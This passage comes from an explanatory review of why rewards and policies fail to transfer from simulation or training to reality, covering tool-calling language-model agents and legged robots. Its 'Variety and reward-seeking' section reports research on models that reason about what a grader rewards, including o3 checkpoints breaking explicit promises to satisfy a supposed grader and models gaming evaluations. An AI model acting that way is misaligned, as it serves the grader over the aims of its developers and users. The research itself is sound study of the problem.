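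Liu and colleagues report no experiment of their own on the reward gap. They write that reward conditions cause the most severe losses, and cite work by Vuddanti and colleagues on recovering from failed tool calls. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the framework paper, reports results consistent with this claim. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested 21 models on 199 short tool-calling tasks, which they altered in 22 ways. Changes to the wording of requests and tool descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, transition changes by about 30, and reward changes by about 40.

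However, the reward changes altered the names and descriptions of tools, for example by adding "_Fast" to the name of a wrong tool. The scoring program still checked for the same correct call, so the reward itself did not change. The most common mistake was to choose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost. Agents that made this mistake were misled by labels, so in the terms used for robots it belongs with the observation gap. The clean score also includes tasks from a source that the reward tests leave out, so a different mix of tasks may account for part of the 40 points.

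The ranking of the gaps depends heavily on which changes the experimenter picks. Typing errors, paraphrases and a switch to Chinese all count as observation changes, but typing errors and paraphrases hardly mattered in AgentRobustBench, while switching to Chinese lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score by 41 points.

### Training on clean tools and on varied ones

Zhou and colleagues also tested three models before and after training with ToolRL, an existing method whose reward gives credit for the right tool name and parameters. This comparison tests how reinforcement learning itself affects transfer. In the transition tests, the first tool call always returned an error, and the agent earned credit only if its next call was correct. The table gives accuracy, calculated from their clean scores and average drops.

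| Model and training data | Clean tasks, before → after training | After a failed call, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, clean | 57% → 70% | 37% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, clean | 61% → 64% | 37% → 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, clean | 52% → 63% | 34% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, varied | 61% → 64% | 37% → 41% |

Training on clean tasks made all three models better at those tasks. All three also became slightly worse at recovering from an error, though each decline alone is small enough to be chance. A 3B model trained to copy correct calls was far more brittle, scoring 60% on clean tasks and about 2% after a failed call.

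The varied training in the last row is domain randomisation applied to software. Zhou and colleagues kept ToolRL's reward and training code but replaced the clean examples with ones containing typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading labels. They deliberately left out tool failures, but the agent still recovered from these more often than the one trained on clean examples. It gave up without a second call in 240 cases, compared with 380 for the other agent, although some of the extra calls were wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing 27% of the transition gap. Just over half of the improvement only restored performance lost in training on clean tasks, since the original model already succeeded 37% of the time.

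Varied training helped most when it included the kind of change used in the test. Accuracy with misleading labels was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training with other kinds of change, and 30.3% when training also included misleading labels. A larger model did not make up for a lack of variety, as LoopTool's 32B model beat its 8B model on clean tasks but did slightly worse after a failed call.

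Some of the errors are messages that the agent isn't authorised to use the tool. An agent that then stops and tells the user scores zero, even though stopping may be sensible. These results also all measure how well a trained policy transfers, so they can't show whether ToolRL's reward would teach an agent to recover if tools failed during training.

### Step-level rewards

An outcome reward scores only the final result, so an agent that makes nineteen good tool calls and one fatal mistake gets no reward. A step-level reward, also called a process reward, scores individual calls or stages of reasoning. It is the counterpart of a shaped reward and carries the same risk of overfitting the training environment.

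If each step's reward is the change in the estimated chance of success, the intermediate estimates cancel when the rewards are added up over an attempt, as in potential-based shaping, so the agent can't gain by taking needless steps. A bonus of 0.1 for every valid tool call adds up instead, and an agent could earn as much from ten needless lookups as from completing a task worth 1 point.

Penalties are also common. *K2-Horizon* subtracts points for unparseable calls, calls to nonexistent tools, and repeated calls. During training, its agent for office tasks improved from 69.3% to 80.3% on the task reward alone, but from 58.9% to 80.2% with the penalties included. About half of the gain in the optimised reward therefore came from avoiding penalties rather than from completing more tasks.

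The penalty for repeated calls could make the agent perform worse outside the sandbox. Repeating a call is wasteful when tools always work, but it is often the right response to a timeout. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 and the task is worth 1 point, a retry is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. An agent trained only with reliable tools would have learned never to retry, though it could learn when to do so from the same reward if it were retrained with unreliable tools. The failure is therefore policy overfitting, not a fault in the reward.

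Other terms could favour the wrong behaviour even after retraining. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a reward for following instructions in Indian languages:

R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep

R_task is the fraction of instructions followed, R_lang is the fraction of words in the right script, and R_rep is a measure of repetition. An answer that follows two of four instructions in the right script scores 0.8, while one that follows three in the wrong script scores 0.75. The designers may want this ranking for text that people will read. But applying the same language term to tool parameters would reward the error that Liu and colleagues describe, because many tools accept only English values.

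The best reward may also depend on chance and on the length of training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards on held-out questions: one for exactly matching the reference answer, one giving partial credit for shared words, and one adding a bonus for correct format to the partial credit. The reward with the format bonus gave the best results in two of the three sets of runs. In the third and longest set, partial credit alone produced the study's highest score, 35% exact matches, up from 9% before training, and the model trained with the exact-match reward improved late. In one of the shorter sets, the run with partial credit alone collapsed severely partway through.

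An agent's score can rise without the agent getting better at using its environment. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) split a search agent's work into four parts: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and extracting the answer. The study assigned each part to either the trained model or its untrained version and measured all 16 combinations with live searches. Writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain from training. Extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already gave well-formed answers. Gains from extracting answers may shrink under a scoring rule that accepts answers in other forms.

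Evidence on learned step-level rewards is harder to interpret. *R2-Write* (2026) trained a model to reflect on and revise its writing, and the rewards for the process and for the final answer rose together. The model's responses became shorter, while those of a comparison model became longer. But the two models started from different checkpoints, so the process reward may not be the cause of this difference.

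### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

The same mathematics applies to language-model agents, but their simulations differ from the real world in software and human behaviour, which don't follow fixed laws with a few unknown constants. A robotics team can measure friction and expect a similar value the next day, but a company can rename a tool overnight, and customers may write differently once they realise that a program is answering.

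Software is easier to simulate than the physical world in one respect, because a sandbox can run an exact copy of the real program, while a physics simulator can only approximate a real floor. People are harder to simulate than programs. A language model playing a customer may be more patient and explain itself better than a real customer, and developers can't correct this from a few recordings, as they can when estimating a motor's delay.

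The reward also differs from the Go1's, which was a formula. No formula can measure whether a reply to an upset customer was helpful, so developers often use another language model as the judge. The judge can make mistakes, and may make new kinds when a changed environment leads to unfamiliar answers. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the judge and adapts the environment along with the agent. Each addition improved training on computer and household tasks, and the full method also did better on unfamiliar tasks. Updating the judge can keep it suited to the agent's current behaviour, but it also changes the reward being transferred.

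Unlike a robot's controller, which has no concept of the formula that scores it, a language model may have been trained on a lot of text about graders and can reason about what a grader would reward. This complicates the use of varied training as a remedy.

### Variety and reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, which may differ from what users or developers want. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that training on a wider variety of environments with the same compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

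As a simplified example, suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. In a single environment, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit that works only there. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 10 can reinforce a habit that works in just one of them, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. Domain randomisation relies on the same effect to remove tricks that suit one simulator. However, the reward usually stays the same, so working out what the grader rewards is useful in every version.

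*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, describes conditions under which training in varied environments favours reward-seeking. Thinking about the grader must help the agent on average, and skill at doing so must carry over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The author calls some of the toy model's assumptions unrealistic, such as that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments. Variety may therefore favour real competence as much as reward-seeking.

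Some evidence supports treating training as selection among behaviours, but not the specific prediction about variety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a similar equation, with one constant fitted to a single run, to predict reward gains across 318 training runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The equation also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

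To measure reward-seeking directly, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

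| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. The comparison is between stages of one run, so it shows an effect of more training rather than more varied training.

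Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the training distribution may not remove the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as one that shares the developer's aims, so training does not favor the second. OpenAI added a small share of examples rewarding beneficial traits to a mostly standard training mixture, and reported broad improvements beyond those examples over baselines with equal compute. This is encouraging evidence for choosing training content carefully, but a reward-seeking model could also score well on evaluations by working out what they reward.

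On 4 December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same method found no reward-seeking in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in too many ways to identify why the results differed. To test the prediction about variety more directly, *Physics of RL* suggests training small models on different numbers of environments and measuring how readily reward-seeking takes over in each.

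## Tests of whether a reward will transfer

Retraining a policy under the new dynamics gives the clearest evidence of whether a reward will transfer, but it is slow, and on a physical robot it wears out the hardware. Easier tests can rule out some bad rewards beforehand. The easiest compares two rewards as formulas without training anything, while others need recorded trials, a range of simulated environments or time on a real robot. None of these easier tests can detect all three failures described at the start: a brittle policy, a reward that favours the wrong behaviour, and a reward that no longer speeds up learning.

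### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Watching a trained policy in the original environment can fail to reveal errors in its reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the agent's reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A, but if a new environment blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

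Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, compares the rewards themselves. It first converts each reward R to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the experimenter chooses. If a designer adds a potential to state s, the reward for leaving s falls, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. The two changes cancel, and the same happens for s′. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance between 0 and 1:

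D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

In an invented example with two places, a dock and a corridor, a robot earns 1 point for every step that ends at the dock and nothing for a step that ends in the corridor. The discount factor γ is 0.9. One designer adds a potential of 10 at the dock. Another adds a bonus of 2 for each move from the corridor to the dock and deducts nothing for leaving the dock.

| Move | Task reward | With potential | With bonus | Standard form, task reward or potential | Standard form, bonus |
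|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.05 |
| Corridor to dock | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Dock to corridor | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With the potential, for instance, the average reward is 5 for leaving the corridor, −5 for leaving the dock, and 0 overall. The standard form for moving from corridor to dock is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5, the same as for the plain task reward.

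The bonus is harmful because a robot that shuttles back and forth earns 3 points every two steps, while one that stays at the dock earns only 2. A distance based on correlating the raw rewards would put the harmful bonus closer to the task reward, at 0.30, than the harmless potential, at 0.38. EPIC gives a distance of 0 for the potential and 0.36 for the bonus.

No transition probabilities appear in the formula, so the result does not depend on how the simulator behaves. Gleave and colleagues use this to prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising reward B when the true reward is A, even in an environment nobody has tested:

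loss ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ measures the size of the true reward. K grows when the policies spend their time on transitions that the experimenter's chosen set rarely includes. The limit is very loose at ordinary distances. In the dock example, K is 4 and the formula allows a loss of more than 160 points, although no policy can earn more than 10 and shuttling loses about 5. The distance would have to be below about 0.02 for the formula to rule out any possible loss.

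The main obstacle to testing a learned reward is that nobody has the true reward to compare it with. Designers of hand-written rewards usually have both the task reward and the shaped one as code, so they can measure the distance between them. But almost any torque or smoothness penalty will make that distance greater than zero, whether or not it changes the robot's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference, so every reward is harmless.

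### Impossible transitions

EPIC scores any combination of two states, including moves no robot could make. A hand-written formula gives a sensible answer for these, but a neural network trained on real movements may not. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, changes only how the random states are drawn:

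C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

S′ now comes from a model of the states that can follow s, and S″ from the states that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels. The table gives each reward's distance from the task reward and, in the last column, the task return of a policy trained on that reward. The results are from a simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls.

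| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| With potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Shaped, with random values for impossible moves | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Network fitted to the shaped reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Network trained on preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |

EPIC gave large distances to two rewards that trained excellent policies. With a simulated robot arm, it also ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order, while DARD ranked them correctly. EPIC's distance from the task reward was slightly smaller for the network trained on preferences (0.17) than for the fitted network (0.18), but policies trained with the preference network returned 33, compared with 82 for those trained with the fitted network.

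DARD's improvement over EPIC depends on the dynamics staying similar after deployment, as Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge, and a test of transfer cannot assume this. In the bridge example, a table of the simulator's advantages matches the live shaped reward on every move the simulator allows. DARD with the simulator's dynamics would therefore give a distance of zero between them, even though an agent retrained on the table goes to the rotten bridge. EPIC would give a nonzero distance, because it also compares the rewards for falling from the bridge into the river, which the simulator does not allow.

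DARD also works poorly on smooth rewards. If each time step is short, all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, and small errors in a learned reward dominate the comparison. In one such maze, the distance for a learned reward was 0.20 under DARD and 0.01 under EPIC. Making the time step five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.02. Many robot rewards are smooth like this, including the speed-tracking terms for walking.

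Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC in 2023. One version replaces each reward by the advantages it gives to actions under a fixed reference policy π, using the environment's dynamics T:

c(R)(s, a) = E_(s′∼T)[ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s) ]

STARC then scales the results to the same size and measures the distance between them, which is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss. The lower limit is possible because the distance applies to only one environment, which is also why a small STARC distance in the simulator gives no assurance about the real robot. The stored table and the live reward again have a distance of zero under the simulator's dynamics, and only a calculation using the real bridge's failure rate would show a difference.

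### Why these distances cannot detect lost guidance

Direct comparison needs to treat differently shaped versions of a reward as equivalent, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this invariance as crucial. But designers add shaping because it changes how an agent learns. In the bouncing-balls test, the shaped reward produced a return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for the task reward on the same training budget, although the distance between the two rewards was zero. The distance would also have been zero if the shaping potential had led the agent away from the goal.

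Wulfe and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they compared 128 randomly weighted rewards for the robot arm. Some rewards that were close to the task reward produced poor policies, mostly because they gave too little credit for approaching the goal. Earlier experiments suggested that these policies would do well with more training. Measuring the distance between rewards can therefore help to find one that favours the wrong behaviour, but testing whether a reward helps an agent learn still requires training an agent.

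### Scoring recorded trials on the real robot

A reward for a real robot should at least score good attempts on that robot above bad ones. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Reward World Models* for rewards written by a language model. They recorded 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks, with people steering a wheeled robot by remote control.

The measure of agreement was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

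In the unguided version, the language model wrote a reward from the task description and the simulator's code. In the guided version, it also received a graph of which reward terms affect success, estimated from simulated robot-hand tasks. It was told to leave out terms with no path to success in the graph.

| Task | Unguided AUC | Guided AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| Lift a pot | 47.9% | 95.3% |
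| Open scissors | 51.3% | 94.5% |
| Average | 53.9% | 96.5% |

With 50 recordings per task, an uninformative reward's AUC can vary by about 8 percentage points either way by chance, so the guided figures are clearly better than guessing but none of the unguided ones is.

A person chose the real robot's movements, which tested the reward separately from any policy, so a brittle controller could not distort the result. The robot's physical dynamics determined the outcome of those movements. The reward also had to work with measurements available outside the simulator.

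A reward can have a high AUC and still be bad. People fail by dropping or missing things, but a trained agent may fail in stranger ways. Yang, Tong and colleagues describe a simulated hand that collected reward by holding the scissors slightly open without completing the task. The AUC cannot reveal such a loophole unless the recordings include a similar failure.

They also scored each recording by its average reward per step, but an agent maximises the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success takes 10 steps at 0.9 points each and a failure lasts 100 steps at 0.5. The success has the higher average but earns only 9 points in total, compared with 50 for the failure. Unless future rewards are heavily discounted, an agent would learn to produce the long failure instead of the success.

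The AUC also does not measure how well a reward guides learning. A reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise would score 100%, even though an untrained policy would learn nothing from it. Yang, Tong and colleagues conclude that their rewards remain valid on physical hardware, but they did not train a policy on it, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the rewards recognise human successes.

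### Searching for environments where the reward fails

Recordings show what happened in one place. A designer with a flexible simulator can look for trouble in many, by searching for the environment e in which the reward's best policy loses most on the task:

max over e of [ J_task(best policy for the task in e) − J_task(best policy for the reward in e) ]

For the bridge with a bonus of 5, the search would vary p, the chance that the bridge collapses. The agent takes the bridge as long as p is below about 0.66, and loses 9p − 0.9 points compared with taking the road. The search would therefore stop just below 0.66, where the loss is about 5 points, the size of the bonus. Random sampling would probably find this fault too, because the bonus does harm over more than half of the range of p. A bonus of 0.5 does harm only when p is between 0.1 and about 0.16, and a few random samples could easily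 miss that range.

The formula assumes that a program can compute how well the task went. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) drops this assumption and has a person judge the behaviour. Its method, which builds on inverse reward design, proposes environments likely to be edge cases for the current reward. The designer looks at the resulting behaviour and revises the reward during development. In a simplified driving task, the car's behaviour in held-out test environments improved faster with this method than when the designer waited for failures to turn up.

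For P23's reward in Hungry Thirsty, such a search would only have to move the food to the opposite corner. But the search can vary only what the simulator represents. If the simulated floor is always rigid, no search will find the soft floor on which a gait fails. The method also needs a planner that finds the best policy in each proposed environment, or poor planning will look like a fault in the reward. This makes the method much easier to apply to simplified driving than to a walking robot.

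### Changing the simulator under a trained policy

Running a finished policy in a different simulator takes less work than tests that require new training. The usual measure is the gap between the average score in training and the average score in the test. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) distinguishes tests with new random starts in the same simulator from tests in which the simulator's settings change. Even new starts can expose overfitting. In one experiment, a simulated arm was trained to throw a ball into one of five boxes from a single random start. Its score on other starts rose slightly at first, then fell as training continued.

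In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested policies across two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. They trained three four-legged robots to find their way through scanned buildings. Policies trained in Habitat with full leg physics always did worse in iGibson, in the same buildings. The table gives the difference in success rate in percentage points.

| Robot | After 12 million steps | After 25 million | After 50 million |
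|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7.8 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| AlienGo | 5.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Spot | 14.0 | 21.6 | 15.6 |

The gap was larger at the end than at the start for every robot, though it shrank once for AlienGo and once for Spot. Truong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Part of the growth may have a simpler cause: a policy that has barely learned the task fails in both simulators, so the gap starts small. Scores in iGibson at each stage would show whether the policies became worse there or just improved more slowly than in Habitat. Both simulators use the Bullet physics engine, so switching between them probably understates the difference between simulation and a real floor.

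The same study trained other policies without leg physics, by moving the robot's body directly to wherever the policy sent it. These policies did better even when the test included leg physics. On a real Spot, they succeeded in all 15 trials, while the two sets trained with leg physics succeeded in 40% and about 67% of theirs. The simpler simulation also ran faster, which allowed about ten times as much practice, so the result reflects both less overfitting and more training. The paper describes one shaped reward for its policies, mostly progress towards the goal and small penalties, so a difference in reward is unlikely to explain the gap.

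Another test keeps the same simulator but widens the ranges of its physical parameters. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) used this test on a 100-kilogram humanoid in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation completed 94.1% of 2,048 simulated walks within the training ranges and 89.5% when they widened the ranges by 10%. They say the test's friction range, 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, is well outside the training range, but their list of training parameters gives 0.6 to 1.4, so the test may not have included any friction values that were new to the policy.

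A loss of less than 5 percentage points suggests a sturdy policy. On the real robot, policies trained this way walked across an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but the robot fell with every one of them on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Another simulated test had predicted this failure better. When Cha and colleagues moved the policies to a different simulator with soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet, the simulated robot fell within six seconds with all three. Walking on the mat involved a kind of physics that training had left out and that widening familiar parameters did not test.

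The paper's own method, which disturbs the simulated joints with forces from randomly generated neural networks, lost only 1.3 points in the wider ranges, and every policy trained with it crossed the mat. The paper gives a single reward design for all the methods it compares, so the differences are again in how well policies transfer.

A second simulator also stops being an independent test once designers use it to choose between rewards. The chosen reward may have scored best partly by luck in those environments, as with the validation scores in GERS.

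### Comparing simulated scores with real ones

Designers use simulated scores to choose between policies, so it matters whether the better policy in simulation is also better in reality. Kadian and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* by scanning a laboratory, building a copy of it in the Habitat simulator, and running nine navigation agents in both places. They measured the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores, which is 1 if the scores plotted against each other lie on a rising straight line.

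The correlation between success rates in simulation and on a real robot was only 0.18 with the settings used in a public competition. Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, whereas a real robot stops. Agents had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts through spaces they could not otherwise pass. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, including the sliding, the correlation rose to 0.84.

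Li and colleagues review more recent versions of this test. RoboWorld generates video of the outcome and has a vision-language model judge it. Across eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. For one two-armed robot, reconstructing the workspace carefully instead of using a standard recipe cut the average error in simulated scores from 17.5 to 7.0 points. The correlation also rose from 0.51 to 0.90, but with only ten combinations of task and policy, chance could explain that rise.

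A simulator's scores can correlate highly with real results and still be inaccurate. If every policy succeeds 30 percentage points less often in reality, the simulator still ranks them perfectly. One video-based simulator in the review reached a correlation of 0.86 for its strongest policy across several kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but underestimated how often the policy succeeded. A method called SureSim estimates the real success rate by combining many simulated runs with a few paired trials, each done both in simulation and on the robot. In the simplest version, if 1,000 simulated runs succeed 80% of the time and the success rate in the paired trials is 15 points lower on the robot, the estimate is 65%. When simulated outcomes hardly predict real ones, the extra simulated runs don't make the estimate more precise.

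When the correlation between simulated and real performance is used to judge rewards, the choice of policies matters. A set that ranges from hopeless to excellent will produce a high correlation even if the simulator ranks the good policies poorly. If the policies were trained by different methods, the correlation is also little help in choosing between rewards. A more relevant test would use policies that differ only in their reward. The Go1 results suggest that such a test could give a low correlation, since Eureka's policy was faster than DrEureka's in simulation but did not move forward on the real robot. A reward search also looks for unusually high simulated scores, which are the most likely to involve tricks such as sliding along walls. A correlation measured on ordinary policies may therefore overstate how well the winner of a search will transfer.

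### Retraining under the new dynamics

To separate all three failures, an experimenter has to train in the new environment and score the results by the task metric. The comparison needs three policies:

1. the old policy, run without further training
2. a policy trained in the new environment on the old reward
3. a policy trained in the new environment on a comparison reward, which is either one designed there or the task metric itself

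Fu, Luo and Levine's maze and ant experiments had the same structure, but used a copied policy instead of the old one. The experimenter should also record how much of the old reward the two new policies earn. The invented numbers below are the distance a robot walks in 20 seconds and the old reward it earns per step. A good policy covers 16 to 18 metres in that time.

| Diagnosis | Old policy | New policy, old reward | New policy, comparison reward | Old reward earned by the two new policies |
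|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old policy was brittle | 3 m | 17 m | 18 m | 0.68 and 0.67 |
| The old reward favours the wrong behaviour | 9 m | 0 m | 16 m | −0.08 and −0.20 |
| The old reward no longer guides learning | 3 m | 0 m | 16 m | −0.02 and 0.60 |
| Inconclusive | 3 m | 0 m | 0 m | −0.02 and −0.02 |

If retraining on the old reward restores good walking, the reward was sound and only the policy had overfitted. In the next two diagnoses, the robot stands still after retraining, so the task metric can't distinguish them. The last column distinguishes them by showing whether the bad policy or the good one earns more of the old reward, the comparison suggested at the start. The figures follow the earlier examples of the heavy load and the slippery floor.

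This comparison is conclusive only when the bad policy earns more reward. If the good policy earns more, an untried bad policy might still earn more than both. The experimenter can check for this by continuing to train the good policy on the old reward. The robot will tend to walk less if the reward favors the wrong behavior, but should keep walking if the reward only fails to guide learning early in training. Training longer from scratch also helps distinguish these problems, because it may eventually overcome poor guidance but will only reinforce behavior that the reward wrongly favors.

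An inconclusive result may mean that the environment is too hard for any reward, or that the comparison reward is too sparse, which is likely if it is the bare task metric. Comparing against both a designed reward and the task metric reduces this second risk. A reward designed in the new environment has an advantage, since someone chose it for doing well there. To make the comparison fairer, researchers can score every policy in fresh variations of that environment and put the same effort into tuning the learning algorithm for each reward.

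To show that the old reward has overfit, and not just that it fails under the new dynamics, the experimenter must also train with both rewards in the original environment, where the old reward has to do better than the other one. These runs also confirm that the old reward still works with the current software and settings. With five random seeds for each combination of reward and environment, the full design takes 20 training runs, half of them under the new dynamics. A second simulator is the natural place to start, since it can reveal that the old reward fails after retraining without putting a robot at risk. If the old reward succeeds there, a smaller version of the comparison on hardware is still necessary, because both simulators may leave out the same physics.
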